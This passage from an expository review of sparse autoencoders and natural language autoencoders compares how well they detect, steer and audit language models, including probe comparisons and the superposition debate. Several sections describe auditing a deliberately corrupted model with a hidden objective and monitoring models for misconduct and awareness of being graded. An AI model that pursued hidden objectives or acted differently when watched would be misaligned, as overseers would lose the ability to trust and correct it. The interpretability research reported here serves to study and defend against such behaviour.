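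Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that researchers would use Gemma Scope 2 to audit and debug AI agents and to develop defences against hallucinations, sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The release uses both of the tools built outside the laboratories. Neuronpedia hosts the demonstration, and the download page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* explains how to load the SAEs with SAELens. The stated purpose of the release is to help other researchers study Gemma, and the release does not show whether Google DeepMind uses SAEs to test Gemini, its main commercial model.

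### Describing activations in words

With an SAE, someone still has to work out what each learned feature means. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the tool that had detected the thoughts about grading. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text.

An NLA consists of two models. The *activation verbalizer* (AV) is a copy of the language model under study. It receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* (AR), which consists of the early layers of another copy, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ is the description, training minimises the average of

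$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by small adjustments that reduce the error. The verbalizer's output is a choice of words, which can't change by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement instead. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the best reconstructions.

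The team measured success by comparing the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the NLA has explained 70 percent of the variance. The NLAs in the paper explained 60 to 80 percent.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary passages. Later, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the words' meaning.

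Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete about someone who grabs a carrot, and at the end of the first line the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

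The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can include invented details. One description of the same couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and try to confirm them by other means.

Researchers have used SAEs to check what an NLA suggests about a model. Opus 4.6 once gave the correct answer to a sum, 491, even though a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA suggested that the model had already worked out the answer itself. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph built from SAE features. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model used the calculator, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92.

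### A second attempt at the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the corrupted version of Haiku 3.5, this time with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained both the NLA and the SAE on general data without the invented documents. According to Anthropic's post about the work, when the agent had no access to the corrupted model's training data, it found the hidden objective 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In the paper, they also report that the agent did better with an NLA, and add that SAEs did not reliably improve the results, with or without access to training data. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models.

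A success rate of 12 to 15 percent means that most audits failed, and the conditions were good for the NLA in several ways:

- The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE at a layer where earlier work had found signs of the objective. NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models at all.
- The NLA started as a copy of the corrupted model, so it had absorbed the invented documents indirectly. The SAE had no such advantage. Anthropic would do the same in a real audit, so this is a genuine strength of the method, but it makes the comparison less even.
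- The researchers changed an earlier marking scheme because it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model.

The NLA mainly helped the agent connect the model's odd habits to their causes. It did not help the agent find significantly more of those habits. When the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, a simple text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

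The result is still a reason for caution about SAEs. In a real audit, nobody knows which documents matter, so the SAE would realistically be trained on general data, and an SAE trained that way did not help here.

NLAs are unlikely to replace SAEs in monitoring soon because they require much more computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of NLA training alone took 16 high-end graphics processors a day and a half. The trained NLA then has to write about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Anthropic can't run it on every token of a training run. An SAE needs only one simple calculation per activation. SAEs are therefore better for scanning many transcripts, and NLAs for examining a few.

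Anthropic has also continued to develop SAEs. In its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published a month after the NLA paper, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson presented a new variety and described SAEs as a valuable tool. Other organizations showed less interest in offering SAEs to the public, and Goodfire retired its public SAE interface in February 2026.

As with SAEs, more than one group had the idea for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version while in its fellowship programme. Ryan Greenblatt, who had questioned Conjecture's artificial data in 2022, proposed something similar with Fabien Roger in 2023. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic. Anthropic added a test on frontier models, which few others could have carried out.

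### How routine the practice is

Anthropic now examines new models with SAEs almost routinely. It has done so in different ways for at least three releases, and has corrected training problems as a result. But it does not attribute any decision to delay, restrict or cancel a release to an SAE feature in its detailed accounts of Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. SAEs are one of several tools Anthropic uses, and it now prefers others for some questions.

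The persona study is evidence that OpenAI has done serious research on a safety problem, and Gemma Scope 2 is evidence that Google DeepMind is willing to fund tools that outsiders can use. Neither shows that sparse autoencoders are a regular part of how the company tests its own commercial models. Either company could be using them this way without publishing it, and Anthropic could stop doing so without announcing it.

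Outsiders also can't judge how well the monitoring works. They don't have access to Claude's activations or the SAEs trained on them, and Anthropic chose the examples in its system cards from a larger number. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the flagged transcripts revealed a real problem, or how many problems the SAE missed that it found by other means. It is also unclear how often a careful reader of the same transcripts would have noticed the misconduct without an SAE.

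## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders deliver what was hoped

Outsiders can't check how well Anthropic's monitoring works, but they can download an SAE for an open model and compare it with the method they would otherwise have used. The early papers included no comparison with linear probes, the obvious practical alternative. When researchers made that comparison, the results were mostly disappointing for SAEs, and one of the three large laboratories scaled back its SAE research.

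The tests concern two separate hopes. Conjecture's researchers wanted to recover the features a model really uses. Safety researchers later also hoped for better ways to detect and control what a model does. An SAE could be useful for detection without finding the true features, and one that found many of them could still perform worse than a simpler tool.

### Detecting a known concept

A linear probe starts from labelled examples, such as passages that do and don't mention a sport. For an activation $x$ it computes

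$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the passages about sport and close to 0 for the rest. To build the same classifier from an SAE, researchers pick the few learned features whose strengths differ most between the two kinds of passage, and use those strengths in place of $x$.

The SAE calculates its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, but they could still help by arranging it better. A probe on a large model has thousands of weights to set, and with only 20 labelled examples it can easily fit patterns that occur in them by chance. If the SAE already has a feature for sport, a probe that detects sport has hardly anything left to learn.

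*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, tested for this advantage where it seemed most likely. The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and made them difficult in four ways: few examples, very unequal numbers of positives and negatives, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. With so many tasks, almost any method will do best on a few by luck, so the team measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods and choosing, for each task, the method that did best on held-out examples.

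SAE probes performed best on some individual tasks, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. The team also tried using SAEs to find mislabelled data and misleading clues in a dataset. SAEs looked promising for both uses until the team found that simple baselines did about as well.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the whole activation was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on new requests of familiar kinds but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. The team had hoped that SAEs would provide a clean feature for harmful intent, which would carry over to new situations better than a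 linear probe. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

The team announced that it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool, but doubted that they would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The team included Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy, Tom Lieberum and Neel Nanda, who had themselves worked on gated SAEs, JumpReLU and Gemma Scope. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also worked with Kantamneni on the 113 tasks, so the two negative results are not completely independent.

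This means SAEs are useful for less than many people had hoped. In its 2022 proposal, Conjecture never promised that they would beat a classifier trained on labelled examples, so their failure to do so is less worrying than the failure of the single-feature probe. Someone monitoring a model would want a concept as important as harmful intent to have its own feature.

### Steering

An SAE feature that detects a concept poorly might still control the model well. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published *AxBench*, a benchmark that tests both detection and control on two Gemma 2 models. Its 500 concepts come from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so each concept has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it.

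For steering, the researchers push the model towards a concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. A language model then gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: whether the concept appears, whether the response follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}$$

which is 1.2 for scores of 2, 1 and 1, and counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A model that babbles about the Golden Gate Bridge in broken sentences therefore gets nothing.

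The table gives average scores over four layers, two in each model. Detection scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. "Difference of means" subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

| Method | Detection | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
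| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Much of the detection problem was due to the features' descriptions. When the researchers chose a feature using labelled examples instead of its description, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but this made no difference to steering. Prompting beat every method that changes activations. This weakens the case for selling steering as a product, though researchers learn nothing from a prompt about how the model works.

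Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov offered an explanation for the AxBench scores later in 2025. The features that are active when a model reads about a concept are often different from those that make it write about that concept. After discarding features with little effect on the output, they got two to three times better steering from SAEs, enough to compete with methods trained on labelled examples. The original scores therefore depended as much on how people chose features as on the features themselves. The Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone* mentions another reply to AxBench, whose title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

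In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested SAEs more strictly, against a supervised dictionary of features built using knowledge of which concepts mattered for a task. The task, which Cunningham's team had used to test its SAEs in 2023, was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. The SAEs found interpretable features but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. Sometimes the SAEs missed a concept the model was using because a stronger one obscured it, and sometimes they split a yes-or-no property into many features.

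### Different runs, different features

Conjecture's researchers had taken agreement between two SAEs as a sign that both had found something real. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, at EleutherAI, applied the same test to a large model in early 2025. They trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each had only 30 percent in common.

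The pattern held across three language models and several SAE designs. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty learned more consistent features than those trained with TopK, the rule many researchers had adopted because it reconstructs activations better.

The other 70 percent aren't necessarily meaningless. If a model has far more features than an SAE has room for, two SAEs could each learn a different selection of real ones. But then no single SAE would give a complete list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't provide a universal list of what the model uses.

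Work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, also from 2025, supports the same conclusion. They trained a second, smaller SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many of these split further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A single feature in one dictionary can therefore be a combination of features in another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites this work when it describes SAE features, considered as mechanisms, as "underdetermined".

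An SAE's reconstruction also loses some of the information in the original activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's residual stream activations with a leading SAE's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI had earlier estimated a tenth for GPT-4. Bushnaq pointed out that both estimates are for an SAE at one layer, whereas tracing a computation through the model requires SAEs at several layers, and the losses may add up. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed.

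These results are strong evidence against the 2022 proposal if it meant that SAEs would recover *the* features of a language model. If it meant that SAEs would find some real structure in activations that isn't visible in individual neurons, the results show that the method is incomplete.

### Good scores from untrained models

Anthropic had noticed in 2023 that features from a scrambled one-layer model could get high autointerpretability scores. Researchers were by then using such scores to compare SAEs, so it mattered whether this result was specific to a very small model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

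They trained TopK SAEs on each trained model and on untrained copies of it. One copy had the model's weights from before training. In another, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average size and spread as the originals. They also made a control in which they replaced each word with new random noise every time it occurred, so that no feature could respond to the word consistently.

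Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, wrote an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones where the feature was active. For Pythia-6.9B, the results for trained and random models overlapped, and the control was near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models'.

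A simple measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens, which measures how widely that activity is spread. A feature active only on "the" has an entropy of $0$, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8\approx 2.1$. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise.

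The sparsity of language may explain why random models do so well. Most words are rare and most concepts are absent from any given sentence, so text is already sparse before a model processes it. A random network can preserve that structure, and an SAE will find it. The SAE is working properly, but the structure it finds comes from the text. A chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues supports this explanation. SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one, perhaps because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, correspond less closely to rare symbols in the input.

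This weakens some of the early evidence more than the rest. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, which Cunningham's team had studied, so the team's comparison may be less affected than similar scores for large models. The experiments in which researchers removed a feature and watched the predictions change don't depend on these scores.

In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues, whose tests on artificial data had gone badly for SAEs, removed learning from part of the SAE instead of from the language model. They kept either the feature directions or the pattern of activity random, and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. If random directions do about as well as learned ones,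 either the tests the field had used to measure its progress are too easy, or the SAE has learned little that matters.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

In every test that SAEs lost to probes, the experimenters already knew what they wanted to detect. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues used this to defend SAEs in June 2025. They argued that SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but good for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones.

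Their main example, from outside AI safety, was finding out why some headlines attract more clicks than others. An SAE splits numerical representations of the headlines into features, a statistical procedure selects the features that best predict clicks, and a language model describes those features in words. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as rival methods and used a tenth or less of the computing.

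A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to label the examples beforehand. Probes can also miss part of a concept. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model might represent cats as pets and cats in biology along different directions, so a probe trained on one would detect the other poorly. This problem is more serious for a concept such as dishonesty.

The defence that SAEs are better than probes at discovery fits Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where an SAE helped researchers notice that features for fake content had grown during training. It fits the hidden-objective exercise less well, since that was also a search for something unknown and SAEs did not reliably help. Probes are also a weak baseline for discovery. The fair comparison is now with a language model that reads thousands of transcripts and reports anything odd, and there is much less evidence on that comparison.

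New designs have brought some improvements. SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues released in 2025, scores SAEs on eight measures. Its results show that better reconstruction and sparsity don't reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on the usual measures but substantially better at keeping concepts separate, and this advantage grew with the size of the SAE. Interest in SAEs continued after DeepMind's announcement, and Neuronpedia now hosts SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, as well as a collection from Alibaba called Qwen Scope.

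### The challenge to superposition

All these tests rest on the assumption that researchers need something like an SAE because single neurons can't usefully be interpreted. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputed that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to create this view in 2020, when he and Chris Olah were among those who presented InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars as an example of one neuron responding to unrelated things.

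Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. A car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, and he and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later layer reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

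His experiments with retrained image models are stronger evidence than either example. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100 percent were after he added improvements that later networks use to help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or its data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and says that a small network has one neuron for cars while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of room, the small ones should have been full of neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures.

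On this account, most of the remaining mixtures come from what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

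For language models, he relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and he treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that the estimate is tentative and depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

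In 2023 Cammarata had led an OpenAI project that judged about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi argues that this figure can't be compared directly with the later one of 90 percent, because both the model and the standard had changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, sampled 500 neurons and found one main meaning in about 70 percent of them. Both figures are for the same model, though the tools and the definition of interpretability still differ from those used in 2023.

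### Objections, and a companion paper

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His complaint is fair because almost any two things share some property, and an investigator determined to find one usually will. An explanation such as "V shapes" is useful when it predicts new cases, like the pool table, and rules others out.

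Nanda also worries that correctly labelling every neuron wouldn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, cites two more sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford, who also worked on AxBench, said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, because naming a machine's parts is only a small portion of explaining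 how it works.

Goodfire answered part of the criticism on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

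Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activity by the circuits it took part in. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That test is lenient, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

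Such neurons are easy to find in small models. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a way of splitting neurons into more specific subunits, describes one in Gemma 3 270M that responds to both web styling and conversational prose. Another responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet it has an automated interpretability score of 0.93. It is hard to see what coarser concept would cover either pair, though Cammarata would expect a small model to have coarser neurons.

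### Measurements on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published by pseudonymous researchers on 28 November, reports measurements on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons must be kept on each token to limit the rise in each model's loss to 2.9 percent. The table covers the four families of *dense* models, which have no experts.

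| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to account for a single token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number someone would have to read rises about twentyfold.

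Goodfire's headline figure also looks less impressive when it includes the tested model's extra expert, which is always on and which Goodfire left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share to 12 percent for the same loss.

These results qualify the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't test whether 90 percent of poles have one main job, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for every token and each could still be perfectly readable. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a difficulty that any such study will face. Neuron descriptions are based on prompts that have already been tried, but people want interpretability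 partly to anticipate behaviour in new situations.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and it remains one. If he is right, it most weakens the case for the 2022 proposal's original target, layers of neurons. Conjecture and Anthropic both began by training SAEs on these layers because they assumed that the neurons themselves made little sense. The case for SAEs on the residual stream is less affected. By inneratom-ai's figures, Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 5,376 numbers. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, their output directions have to overlap there, so some form of superposition is unavoidable. But if the neurons do have clear meanings, researchers might use those output directions as their dictionary instead of training one.

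Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, have begun to try this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases.

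*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks much like those used to test SAEs. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.
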